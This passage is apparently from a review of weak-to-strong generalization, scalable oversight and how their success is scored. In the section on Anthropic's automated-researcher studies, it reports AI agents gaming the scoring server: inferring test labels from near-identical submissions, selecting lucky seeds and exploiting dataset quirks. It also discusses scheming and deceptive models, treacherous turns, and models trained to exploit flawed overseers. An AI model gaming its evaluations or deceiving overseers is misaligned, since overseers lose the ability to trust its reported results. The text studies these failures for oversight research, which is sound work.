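On CosmosQA, the entire gain depended on the classifier and therefore on correct labels from elsewhere. This may be realistic, since people overseeing a superhuman system would have reliable answers to some easier questions. But the classifier has to work on the harder ones. After training on ARC, it predicted which SciQ questions the model would get right with an AUC of 89%. On GSM8K mathematics problems, its AUC was 48%, slightly worse than guessing.

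The confidence loss was unreliable in the same experiments. On BoolQ, it raised PGR from 18% to 33% when Qwen-1.8B was the supervisor, but lowered it from 4% to −11% with the much weaker GPT-2. Burns and colleagues, by contrast, had found the loss most useful when the gap between the models was large.

### Supervisors labelling unfamiliar data

In the experiments so far, the supervisor learned the task on the same kind of data that it later labelled. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) instead had the supervisor label a different kind of data. They compare this to a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine.

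In the first test, the supervisor learned to classify ordinary photographs from ImageNet and then labelled images from ImageNet-C, which contains photographs degraded in 19 different ways. The student was trained and tested on the degraded images. For 11 of the 19 types, the student did worse than its supervisor, so PGR was negative. In the original study, almost all the scores were positive.

They then used wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue images from new hospitals and satellite images from a different period. Supervisors averaged 45.6% accuracy and students 46.8%, with an average PGR of 1.8%. The ceiling model was trained on correct labels for the new data but the supervisor was not, so the gap between them reflects this difference in training as well as the supervisor's smaller capacity.

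Jeon and colleagues propose a remedy called RAVEN, in which several supervisors label the data and the student learns how much weight to give each one. Training begins with the examples on which all the supervisors agree. In most cases, the student learned to give the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, without seeing any correct labels. With three supervisors, average PGR was 16.1%, compared with 10.4% when all supervisors had equal weight. Jeon and colleagues describe this as a 55% improvement, but in accuracy it is a gain of 1.8 percentage points.

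On the satellite images, PGR and accuracy ranked two methods in opposite orders. RAVEN with three supervisors had an accuracy of 29.5% and a PGR of 10%, while another method had an accuracy of 28.7% and a PGR of 13%. The second method used seven supervisors, each trained on different data, so the two methods probably had different floors.

### When debate supplies the labels

A few researchers have combined weak-to-strong training with debate. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), two auxiliary models argue for several rounds over whether an answer to a SciQ question is correct. The weak model reads each side's final explanation and labels the answer, and the strong student trains on these labels.

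*Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) applies the PGR formula to a framework that includes debate. Its ablation study removes one component at a time, and the PGR is 60% without the confidence loss, 55% without the intermediate models and 70% without the extra training on the task's text. The study does not test the framework without debate, so these figures cannot show what debate contributed.

Debate's contribution is hard to measure because debate can improve the supervisor as well as the student. Suppose the weak model labels 60% of answers correctly alone and 70% after reading a debate, a student trained on the debate-aided labels scores 78%, and the ceiling is 90%. The student's PGR is 60% if the floor is the weak model's accuracy alone, and 40% if the floor is its accuracy after debate. The higher figure includes what the student would have gained from unaided labels, so isolating the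 effect of debate requires training another student on those labels. If that student scores 72%, its PGR is 40% from the 60% floor, which means debate added 20 percentage points of PGR.

Two debate studies from 2026 score the judge's verdicts directly. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tracks the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 when verdicts are unrelated to the truth and 1 when they are all correct. Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1. When they varied the judge's size and prompt, the score for debate stayed within 0.014, but the score for consultancy varied more. A PGR with consultancy as its floor would therefore have changed with the prompt.

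### Whether equal scores mean the same thing

The weak-to-strong studies share a formula, but they differ in almost everything that goes into it.

| Study | Underlying score | Floor | Ceiling | Role of correct answers in tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Accuracy | Small model trained on the task | Large model trained on correct labels | Checked repeatedly during development; GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks held out |
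| EleutherAI | ROC AUC | Small model trained on the task | Large model trained on correct labels | Weak labels decided when to stop training |
| Shi and colleagues | Share of problems solved | Ready-made chat model | Large base model trained on correct solutions | Reported the best of many thresholds on the test problems |
| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Accuracy | Small model trained on the task | Large model trained on correct labels | Correct labels from other datasets trained the classifier |
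| Jeon and colleagues | Accuracy, or how often GPT-4o preferred the output | Small model trained on different data | Large model trained on correct labels for the new data | Validation loss decided the learning rate and length of training |

Results with nearly the same PGR can therefore describe very different achievements:

| Task | Supervisor and student | Floor | Result | Ceiling | PGR | Points gained |
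|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2, Qwen-14B | 64.7 | 77.9 | 93.4 | 46% | 13.2 |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B, Qwen-14B | 83.8 | 88.1 | 93.4 | 45% | 4.3 |
| Detecting paraphrases | Qwen-1.8B, Qwen-14B | 90.35 | 92.6 | 95.4 | 45% | 2.25 |
| US medical exam questions | Qwen2.5-0.5B, Meditron-7B | 25.7 | 26.5 | 27.6 | 43% | 0.8 |

The first two rows, from *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, have the same student model, task, ceiling and PGR, but the student with the weaker supervisor makes almost twice as many errors, 22% compared with 12%. That difference would matter more than the PGR to anyone deciding whether to rely on the student. The paraphrase result comes from Shi and colleagues. In the last row, from RAVEN under distribution shift, even the ceiling model answers barely more than a quarter of the questions correctly, so a PGR of 43% is almost no help in deciding whether to trust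 the student.

A less accurate student can also have a higher PGR. In an image experiment by Burns and colleagues, AlexNet, a fairly weak classifier, supervised two versions of a stronger model, DINO. The smaller version reached 60.7% accuracy and a PGR of 58%. The larger one was more accurate, at 64.2%, but its PGR was 42% because its ceiling was 11 points higher.

The same pair of models can produce different scores. Jeon and colleagues repeated the experiment with AlexNet and the larger DINO model on ordinary ImageNet photographs, following the original set-up. Their average accuracies give a PGR of 61% for plain training, compared with 42% in the original. The ceilings were almost identical. About three quarters of the difference comes from a more accurate student, possibly because Jeon and colleagues searched for a good learning rate. The rest comes from a supervisor that was 1.7 points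 less accurate. Although the method was the same, the difference of 19 percentage points is as large as many of the improvements that papers report for new methods.

The most comparable results come from two papers that both used SciQ, Qwen-1.8B and Qwen-14B, along with training settings from OpenAI's published code. Their floors are the same and their ceilings differ by 0.1 points. Shi and colleagues report a PGR of 61% for the two-stage method, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports 71% for its own method, which includes a classifier that used correct labels from ARC. Without that classifier, its accuracy is 89.9%, compared with 89.7% for the two-stage method. This 0.2-point gap is smaller than the difference between the two papers' results for plain training (88.1% and 88.6%), so there is no sign that either method is better without correct labels.

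That comparison works because the floors and ceilings match, and when they match, accuracy alone gives the same ranking as PGR. Floors and ceilings differ most across different tasks and models, where accuracies are not comparable and PGR is supposed to be most useful. Equal PGRs there mean only that two students recovered the same fraction of two different gaps.

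## What happened when AI agents optimised the performance gap score

In earlier weak-to-strong experiments, people devised a method and then calculated PGR to see how well it had worked. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents devised the methods themselves and tried to maximise PGR.

### Nine agents and a scoring server

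The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it could write code and train models. The agents shared findings on a forum. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The researchers picked this pair because their performance gap was large, the teacher did better than chance, and a training run took less than two hours.

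The main task used chat preference data, and the student had to predict which of two chatbot answers was better. Burns and colleagues had recovered only about 10% of the gap on a similar reward modelling task. Part of the test data came from the same collections as the training data, and the rest came from two other collections to check whether methods also worked out of distribution.

The researchers kept the correct labels out of the sandboxes. An agent could send its student's predictions to a server an unlimited number of times, and the server returned a PGR each time. The agent could also use a wider range of methods than Burns and colleagues had considered, including ones that draw out what the student already knows without generalising from the weak labels.

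Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or roughly $22 per agent-hour. Anthropic's announcement, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), describes a score of 1 as the best the strong model could do, although student models in other studies have scored above 1.

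The comparison with the two researchers is uneven. They tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more time (two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours). People also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague suggestion to start with, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. A second team of nine agents without these suggestions soon converged on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score, so less than 0.69. There was only one team of each kind, so the suggestions may not have caused the difference, but if they did, they raised the score by at least 0.28, more than the researchers' own methods had recovered.

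The agents also chose between methods using the same test data that produced the PGR of 0.97. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set a validation set, which is data used to choose a method rather than to grade the final choice. Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. Suppose the gap is 15 points and the test has 1,000 questions. Noise in the student's score alone then gives PGR a standard error of about 0.09. If 100 methods all had a true PGR of 0.5 and their errors were independent, the best would score about 0.73. Real methods share many errors, so the inflation is probably smaller, and it is very unlikely to explain most of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97. It could easily explain the difference between a method at 0.93 and one at 0.97.

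### How one of the winning methods works

The highest-scoring method that Wen and colleagues describe in detail had a PGR of 0.93. It has six steps:

1. Show the strong model each pair of answers in both orders and record its internal activations. Then fit a probe, a simple classifier that reads those activations, so that its verdict reverses when the order does. This needs no labels.
2. The probe sorts answers into two groups but doesn't indicate which group is better. Choose the interpretation that agrees with the weak teacher on most pairs.
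3. Draw a new training set that favours pairs on which the probe and the teacher confidently agree, and mostly leaves out pairs on which they disagree.
4. Train the strong model on this set once, using the teacher's labels.
5. Make small random changes to the trained weights and test them on 200 unlabelled pairs. Move the weights in the directions that make the model's predictions more confident and more consistent between the two orders. Repeat.
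6. Do all this with 16 random seeds and average the 16 students' predictions, ignoring the most extreme ones.

The score in step 5 multiplies consistency by confidence. A model that gives the same answer a 90% probability in both orders gets 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. A model that gives 90% to whichever answer comes first gets 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The first model gets 0.8 even if its answer is wrong, so this step works only if the student already leans towards the right answers.

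The teacher still supplies labels for training, but the probe and the consistency score come from the strong model alone. Finding out how much of the 0.93 depends on the teacher would require rerunning the method with a worse one. PGR doesn't measure this, because the formula only compares the student's score with the teacher's, whatever the student learned from. This matters because methods that rely on a model's own consistency can fail. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested label-free methods, and others that train on easy questions in the hope of doing well on hard ones, against three realistic difficulties and found that no technique did reliably well.

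### Other datasets and a larger model

The researchers then applied two of the agents' chat methods to mathematics and code, where the student has to judge whether a solution is correct. They let themselves retune the settings but not change the methods. Anthropic reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline for code. The other method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics and a negative PGR on code. According to Wen and colleagues, it relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker on code.

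They also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems and data about which chat answers were more helpful. The gain was 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which is within the noise. This figure is in points, so it cannot be compared with the PGRs on the other datasets.

Anthropic's two accounts of this trial disagree about which method was tested. The announcement describes it as the agents' most effective method, while the technical report by Wen and colleagues identifies it as "EM posterior", which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data. The technical report is more likely to be right, because it names the method and uses the way it works to explain the failure. If the report is right, the published results don't show how the best method would perform on a production model.

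EM posterior starts from the strong model's own preference between two answers, estimates how reliable the weak teacher is on pairs of that kind, and combines the two with Bayes' rule. The student then trains on the resulting probabilities. Suppose the strong model gives the first answer a 70% probability, and the teacher prefers the second but is right only 60% of the time on such pairs. The combined probability for the first answer is

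(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

so the method overrules the teacher. If the strong model had given the first answer only 52%, the result would be 0.42 and the teacher's label would stand. On the Sonnet data, the model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited those preferences badly, since they only asked for an immediate choice between A and B and did not let the model reason first.

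The method that failed on code seems to be the same one, since it also depended on the strong model's untrained predictions. If so, the two failures probably have the same cause, and the code result was an early sign that the method would fail on Sonnet.

### Raising the score without weak supervision

The researchers had the agents optimise on chat data because mathematics and code proved too easy to game. On mathematics, an agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so its student did not need the teacher. On code, the solutions came from several language models, and an agent worked out which solutions probably came from the same model and which models tended to be right. Another agent wrote tests and ran the code.

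Some agents exploited the scoring server. They compared the scores of nearly identical submissions to work out the correct labels for the few test questions they were least sure about. In an extreme case, an agent trained students with many random seeds, kept the one with the best test score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each patch. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries.

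The out-of-distribution tests missed some of the shortcuts because such tests catch only shortcuts that stop working on the new data. The mathematics test used problems from a different competition, but the most common answer could still be the right one. The code test used harder problems from the same collection, where running a program would still show whether it worked. Testing on more data of this kind would not have helped. Wen and colleagues recommend having agents optimise on several domains at once and then testing their methods on entirely new datasets.

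It isn't always obvious which tricks should count as cheating. The two-stage method that Shi, Cheng and colleagues used for mathematics also relied on frequent answers, but those came from the models in training, whereas the disqualified agent apparently exploited the way the dataset was built. Running a program is a useful way to check whether it works, but in this experiment it bypasses both the teacher and the student. PGR doesn't distinguish between these sources of information, so people have to decide which ones a method may use.

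### Why the researchers chose this problem

Anthropic says the problem it chose is unusually well suited to automation because it has "a single, objective measure of success that the models can optimize against", and that most alignment problems are much less neat.

Besides convenience, Anthropic gives a reason that concerns oversight. If agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked across domains, developers could use those methods to train agents on fuzzier tasks, such as planning a research project. The methods would have to transfer to tasks with no answer key, so supporting this reason would take much more than a high PGR on chat data.

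PGR is objective in that a server can calculate it without human judgement, but people still chose the models, the data and the ceiling, and decided which entries to disqualify. Bowkis and colleagues say people still have to do the fuzzy tasks at this stage of automation, including judging whether an agent has improved alignment or merely gamed a metric. They expect agents to design the metrics eventually, and any flaw in such a metric would then affect all the research that optimises it.

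### The August study with other benchmarks

Two of the April researchers, Wen and Kirchner, also worked on a second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which did not use weak-to-strong training as its test problem. The paper names scalable oversight as an example of a task that is hard to supervise, unlike failures such as deception and sycophancy, which have public benchmarks. That description doesn't contradict the April study, which used weak-to-strong training as a measurable stand-in for oversight, but the August study does not treat PGR as a benchmark for oversight itself.

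The agents, now running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten failures separately. Their score has the same form as PGR, but with the untrained model's score as the floor and a perfect score as the ceiling, so it doesn't depend on how well anyone trains a ceiling model. The agents optimised the geometric mean of this score over three to five benchmarks, which penalises uneven progress. For example, closing 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps gives an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. A method that fails to improve any one of the benchmarks gets zero overall.

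Chen and colleagues also closed some of the loopholes from April. Agents submitted a trained model instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. A monitor read their code before each run, and the researchers tested the results on a hidden benchmark. The top method for each failure beat the untrained model on that benchmark in all ten cases. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

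A side experiment shows the reason for using several benchmarks. A team that optimised for a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads) closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two related benchmarks, the team's method widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other. Three more teams each optimised for a single benchmark of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. All three improved on their own benchmark, but their winning methods made almost no difference, on average, on the benchmarks the teams had not seen.

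Near the top of the ranking, a higher performance gap score may also stop indicating a safer model. For deception, Chen and colleagues took four methods from different points in the ranking and had another AI system audit the trained models in conversation, where a lower audit score meant a safer model. The method near the bottom scored 8.1, one at the 10th percentile 7.0, one near the middle 5.4 and the top method 5.7. Prompt injection showed a similar pattern. The researchers audited only four methods for each of these two failures, and they present this as an open question.

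The two published versions of the study describe the benchmarks differently. In the version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner write that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The paper refers only to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations". This more cautious wording is better because the benchmarks didn't cover everything. The researchers rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability, but instruction-following scores still fell by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the ten failures. The test was too small for drops of that size to count as significant.

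One experiment in the August study is closer than the Qwen experiment to the problem that PGR represents, because a weaker system was improving a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to fix all ten failures in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released model. However, the difference in capability was small, and the agents had optimised the same kind of audit that produced the 65%.

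### PGR as a target

The April result is good evidence that PGR is useful for searching for better methods. The agents found methods far better than the ones two researchers had tuned, and a method found on chat data worked almost as well on mathematics. The single-benchmark teams' methods transferred much less well in August. The best method may have drawn on knowledge that the student had in both subjects, or the mixture of sources in the chat test may have ruled out narrower tricks. It is hard to know, because only two methods were tested for transfer and one of them failed on code.

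The result is much weaker evidence about oversight because the agents raised the same score by training on weak labels, drawing out what the student already knew, and exploiting quirks in the data. These methods would differ greatly in value to someone supervising a superhuman system, and the researchers could tell them apart only by reading what the agents had done.

Arcadia Impact, an AI safety group, ran three automated research projects with Claude agents and found that researchers often got a mistaken impression from reading the logs. In one project, a researcher thought that every agent had done useful work, but one agent had submitted more than ten near-duplicates to exploit noise in the score. In the most successful project, the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately. Since they couldn't improve it further, they devised harder tests of their own and produced a useful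 result.

When Arcadia Impact reran two of the projects with somewhat different teams, the agents adopted much the same strategies and made the same mistakes. If someone repeated the April study, similar shortcuts would therefore probably reappear. It is less certain that the agents would reach 0.97 again, and we can't tell from a single pair of small models how much of the gap the agents would recover with a much stronger student.

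## Arguments over what a high score would show

The agents in Anthropic's April 2026 study reached a PGR of 0.97, but researchers who accept that figure can still disagree about whether it is progress toward overseeing a superhuman system. They have different standards for success, and the usual measures fit some of those standards much better than others.

### Standards that conflict

The simplest standard is high average accuracy, which Khan et al. and Kenton et al. apply when they ask whether debate makes judges right more often. A stricter standard requires the gap to close completely. Burns et al. call generalization perfect when PGR is 1, and Zhou et al. want alignment under non-expert supervision to approach what experts could achieve.

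Samuel Bowman, in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, wants judges to be right whenever a debate resolves, and doesn't mind if many debates end without a verdict. A judge who finds one debater clearer and more cooperative should still answer 50–50 if that debater has not given fully satisfactory reasons. Judges who are cautious in this way can score lower on accuracy. Suppose one judge gives confident verdicts on all 100 questions and gets 84 right. Another gives confident verdicts on only 60, of which 59 are right, and guesses between two answers on the rest. The cautious judge's expected accuracy is lower, at 79%, even though only one of that judge's confident verdicts is wrong, compared with 16 of the other's.

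Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues want honesty to be the best strategy for the AI system, which they measure with ASD.

Bowman and colleagues want non-experts to succeed on the first attempt, without correction from experts. But in their full procedure, researchers revise the oversight technique after each expert review. At the end, they judge whether any technique of that type is good enough and, if not, how often it fails and how harmful the failures are likely to be. A high score after many rounds of revision doesn't show that the technique would have worked the first time.

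| Standard | Who applies it | Closest measure |
|---|---|---|
| High average accuracy | Khan and colleagues; Kenton and colleagues | Judge accuracy |
| Fully closed gap | Burns and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues | PGR, or sandwiching with an expert ceiling |
| Right whenever a debate resolves | Bowman | Accuracy on confident verdicts, with the share of debates that resolve |
| Honesty as the best strategy | Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | ASD |
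| Success on the first attempt | Bowman and colleagues | Sandwiching with a method fixed in advance and expert review only at the end |

### Why closing the gap might count as alignment

The best argument for these measures rests on how Bowman and colleagues define alignment. They call a model capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as fine-tuning or showing it a few solved examples, makes it perform well. They call a capable model misaligned if it performs poorly when simply asked to do the task. By this definition, closing the gap between what a model can do and what it does when asked is progress on alignment.

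*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) describes a similar gap. GPT-3 seemed to have learned enough about illness to give better advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it continued a prompt as a random internet user might. Cotra saw getting the model's best advice, and knowing when it was giving that advice, as a small version of the problem with superhuman models.

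The definition fits sandwiching better than it fits PGR. In weak-to-strong experiments, the ceiling represents capability in this sense, because it is the strong model's score after fine-tuning on correct labels. But the floor is the weak supervisor's score, not the strong model's score when it is simply asked. In the earlier example, the student's accuracy fell from 45% to 40% during training, and the ceiling was 70%. PGR was 40%, even though the gap between the student's accuracy and the ceiling, which is the gap in the definition, had grown from 25 to 30 points.

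The definition also counts a model as misaligned whether it misunderstands a prompt or deliberately withholds the answer, but it excludes a deceptive model that performs well when asked. Even a misunderstanding can be hard to demonstrate. Bowman and colleagues concede that their prompting tests were weak evidence that their assistant was misaligned. They treated the higher score of people working with the assistant as initial evidence of misalignment, but those people may also have raised the score by contributing knowledge the assistant lacked.

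A second argument for the measures is that they give researchers practice. Cotra hopes that if many people work on getting the best out of current models, they will meet problems such as a "treacherous turn" while models are still too weak to cause a catastrophe. In a treacherous turn, a system behaves well until it is powerful enough not to need to. Burns and colleagues add that if their findings never helped with today's models, that would be evidence that they were on the wrong track. But they don't consider usefulness today sufficient, and they warn that alignment researchers often favour it over a close analogy to the future problem.

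### Ability and intentions

A high score shows that researchers got an ability out of a model, but not what the model is trying to do. A model that intended to deceive its overseers could score as well as an honest one on any test it recognised. The plan Burns and colleagues describe for using weak-to-strong methods assumes that this problem won't arise at the start, because pretrained models will be highly intelligent but have no long-term goals, and so no reason to fake good behaviour. They say this assumption may not hold and that researchers should test it.

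In *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Ansh Radhakrishnan proposes two tests. The first, for models that are not scheming against their overseers, is sandwiching, in which researchers withhold the correct answers and try anything else that might improve performance. The second is for models that might be scheming. A "red team" prepares copies of the model that try to undermine an oversight method, and a "blue team" then has to show that the method still works with those copies.

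The second test may be too harsh on methods that examine a model's internal activations. The red team can challenge such a method only if it is allowed to alter those activations, and a real scheming model probably couldn't alter them so freely. Radhakrishnan is unsure how anyone could gain much confidence that weak-to-strong methods work on scheming models, but does not consider this a fatal problem.

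He also suggests a way to make sandwiching more like the real case. Some tasks that people can check, such as designing secure cryptographic protocols, may be as hard as the safety research that people cannot check. Developers could use such tasks to train and test the models they plan to deploy. They would then rely on good behaviour carrying over from one subject to another, rather than from easy problems to hard ones. But a scheming model could probably tell the two subjects apart and behave well only on the one that people can check.

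Cotra had a related exchange with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who commented on a draft of the sandwiching proposal. One of them wanted researchers to find the medical knowledge inside GPT-3 and get the model to apply it, instead of putting new outside pressure on a system nobody understood. Cotra was interested but doubted that methods for finding such knowledge would still work when a model used concepts that people lacked.

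Another commenter pointed out that overseers who can see a model's reasoning can reward right answers reached for the right reasons. Cotra worried that a model might then learn to look good to the tools. A second MIRI researcher thought this risk was manageable because a good overseer can avoid being fooled by a simple training process, though probably not by a model that is actively deceiving it. None of the shared scores would distinguish these cases.

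Debate partly answers the objection because it gives one debater a reason to mislead. Bowman and colleagues see this as an advantage for sandwiching, since even a normally helpful model will then test the overseer realistically. The test is less realistic when the model lies poorly, as GPT-4 did in the experiments by Michael and colleagues.

### Rewarding a model for exploiting its overseer

A variant of sandwiching builds the intention to cheat into the model's reward. The experimenters use two overseers, a flawed one and a reference overseer without the flaw, and train the model on

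reward = R_o + α(R_o − R_r)

Here R_o is the flawed overseer's score, R_r is the reference overseer's score, and α sets the strength of the incentive to cheat. Suppose the flawed overseer scores two answers 3 each, but the reference overseer scores the first 3 and the second 1. With α = 0.5, the first answer earns 3 and the second earns 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. This rewards the model for finding answers that only the flawed overseer overrates. If the two overseers always agree, the extra term is zero.

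The experimenters tried this on a simplified version of the word game Codenames. A model sees six good words and four bad ones, and gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it hits a bad one. The true score is the number of good words it guesses. The model, a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, trained with three kinds of oversight:

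- In the basic version, the overseer works out the score by comparing the clue with every word.
- In consultancy, the model names the good words it expects the program to guess. The overseer checks only those against the bad words, so it doesn't matter if it is too lazy to go through all the good words.
- With critiques, a second model looks for a bad word that the program would guess before one of the named words. The overseer checks only those objections, so it doesn't matter if it would have overlooked a bad word.

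With a careful overseer and no incentive to cheat, the final scores were about 3.3, 3.1 and 2.95, respectively. Critiques needed about a quarter as many comparisons per clue as the basic version, but the model took longer to train.

The incentive did expose weaknesses that a normal test could miss. In the basic version, with an overseer that ignored one bad word, an α of 0.375 lowered the true score by about 0.65 but the overseer's score by only about 0.05, so someone who saw only the overseer's score would hardly have noticed. Consultancy was harder to exploit, and the true score fell by only about 0.3 even with an overseer that ignored two bad words and an α of 0.75.

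This method comes closer to testing the standard that honesty should be the best strategy, because it shows how strong an incentive a model needs before cheating becomes the better strategy. It is less informative about human overseers, because the experimenters programmed the overseer's flaws, and the rules of each version already determined which flaws it would fix. Neither consultancy nor critiques helped with an overseer that misjudged how similar two words were, and people may well have biases of that kind in their final judgements. The model also pursued its reward openly during training, whereas a scheming model might wait until after the test.

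### Rare failures and blind spots

An average score counts a harmless mistake the same as a disastrous one. Even if an overseer makes no mistakes on 1,000 randomly chosen test cases, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. Over a million similar cases, that would be up to about 3,000 failures. Failures in real use could be even more common if a model chose when to cheat.

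Letting overseers abstain helps only if they can tell when they are likely to be wrong. The published figures from the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues imply that the combined vote of people using the assistant was at maximum confidence for about 16 of its 22 errors on MMLU and about 11 of its 14 errors on QuALITY, so accepting only the most confident answers would have removed few of the errors. The researchers concluded that their method was not reliable enough for high-stakes use.

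Human debates had a similar problem. After months of practice, judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions, and Bowman saw no easy way to fix this. When an audience member asked what would happen if both debaters were confidently wrong in the same way, he replied that the judge has to verify the evidence and logic. He added that a successful debate will often be close to a proof, which could make it very long and expensive. The short debates that Khan and colleagues scored are therefore a limited test of the method he has in mind.

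Another questioner suggested that if judges have blind spots, the best strategy in a debate may be to hide errors there. Bowman expects careful judges to learn to avoid a fallacy after enough people have pointed it out, and would use a small group of highly trained judges. But he accepts that the method would fail if no training could correct some flaws in human reasoning. High average accuracy doesn't rule out such flaws, because current debaters may not have found them.

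How reliable the result must be also depends on how people use it. Burns and colleagues distinguish a reward model, whose scores another model is trained to maximize, from an "oracle" that people question by hand. An oracle could help researchers find a better method even if it sometimes failed. A reward model has to withstand much more optimization pressure, and Burns and colleagues list as an open question whether one with a high PGR could do so.

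### Copying the supervisor's errors

One of the MIRI researchers asked that anyone claiming an oversight method scales also list conditions that held during the experiment but might not hold later. For example, the AI may have been too weak to model human psychology in detail, or the test cases may have resembled the training cases. Burns and colleagues provide part of such a list, including two important differences between their experiments and the future problem.

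Future models, having learned to predict people, will probably copy their supervisors' errors more easily than current ones do. In the original experiments, larger students agreed with their supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did. That trend would be encouraging if it continued, but those students had not been specially trained to predict small models, and PGR with plain training fell almost to zero when the researchers made copying trivial.

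The second disanalogy, which they call pretraining leakage, is that the strong model's pretraining data may already contain examples of people doing the task well. For example, it probably included science questions like those in the SciQ dataset. Nobody will have written examples of superhuman work for a future model to train on, so its superhuman knowledge may be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues partly answer this by citing their image experiment with AlexNet and DINO, in which the strong models were pretrained without labels and still did better than their supervisor. This is weaker evidence about superhuman knowledge, since people can classify those pictures too.

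An online exchange shows how hard it is to tell how much copying went on. Using the published graphs for the language tasks, one commenter made a rough estimate that the supervisor was right on about 60% of questions. The student disagreed with it on a tenth of those, which gives 6 percentage points of new errors. On the 40% that the supervisor got wrong, the student agreed with it about 70% of the time, which gives another 28 points. The commenter therefore put the student's error rate at 34% and attributed 28 of those points to copying.

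Another commenter replied that this overstates the effect, because two models can make the same mistake on a hard question even if neither has learned from the other. If the strong model would have missed 15 of those 28 points' worth of questions even after training on correct labels, copying could explain at most the other 13. A direct test would compare the student's answers with the ceiling model's, question by question, which PGR doesn't do. The person whose optimism started the exchange pointed out that copying became less common as students grew larger, but the first disanalogy applies here too.

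Theoretical work also suggests that the weak model's quality limits how well the strong model can perform. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the strong model's classification error. The bounds imply that the weak model needs to be accurate on new cases and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence should match how often it is right. They also imply that the strong model should not train for too long on the weak model's labels. Both conditions are hard to check when nobody knows the right answers.

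### Whether experts are the right reference

Some of Cotra's readers questioned what matching the experts would prove. One expected that projects relying entirely on human feedback would produce work that looked good to people but wasn't. This reader thought sandwiching was the most promising part of the proposal because experts could expose the difference. But the reader saw an 80% chance that nobody would solve it in a way that worked across subjects without major conceptual progress, and expected most of the impressive results to avoid the hard part. Cotra replied that nobody knew how hard it was because so few people had tried.

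Another reader objected that experts and non-experts can disagree about values without either group being mistaken. If crowdworkers mostly oppose abortion and experts mostly support abortion rights, it is unclear why a good method should turn the crowdworkers' feedback into the experts' answers. The reply was that people rarely think to mention the values that matter most for avoiding catastrophe. For example, someone who asks for a fusion generator design probably also wants one that nobody can easily turn into a bomb. Sandwiching seems much better suited to that kind of omission than to moral disputes, where the experts' answers may not be a ceiling.

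The second MIRI researcher worried that getting a model to give good medical advice would mostly involve work specific to medicine, and preferred to ask researchers to make GPT-3 honest. Cotra thought this would lead researchers to correct errors that people could already notice, and saw usefulness as a sign that they had chosen a hard enough problem, not as the goal itself. The MIRI researcher found this a good point but still expected a lot of irrelevant product engineering. Both concerns affect how to interpret the scores, because a method can close a gap by solving problems specific to one subject, or because the gap was easy to close.

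### Whether weak-to-strong generalization is scalable oversight

In 2025, a forum user asked whether weak-to-strong generalization is an alignment technique at all. The question listed four definitions of scalable oversight from earlier work:

- ensuring safe behaviour with limited access to the true objective
- training an agent with sparse human feedback
- providing reliable supervision that remains effective once models reach roughly human-level performance
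- judging whether an AI system's action is good, even if the system is very smart and knowledgeable

All four describe a problem, and weak-to-strong experiments look like a small model of it, so a training method that did well in them could count as a scalable oversight method. But researchers often use "scalable oversight" and "weak-to-strong generalization" for different kinds of solution. Radhakrishnan says scalable oversight makes the overseer stronger, while weak-to-strong generalization makes the AI system learn the right thing from an overseer who is still weak. Burns and colleagues also contrast their approach with improving human supervision.

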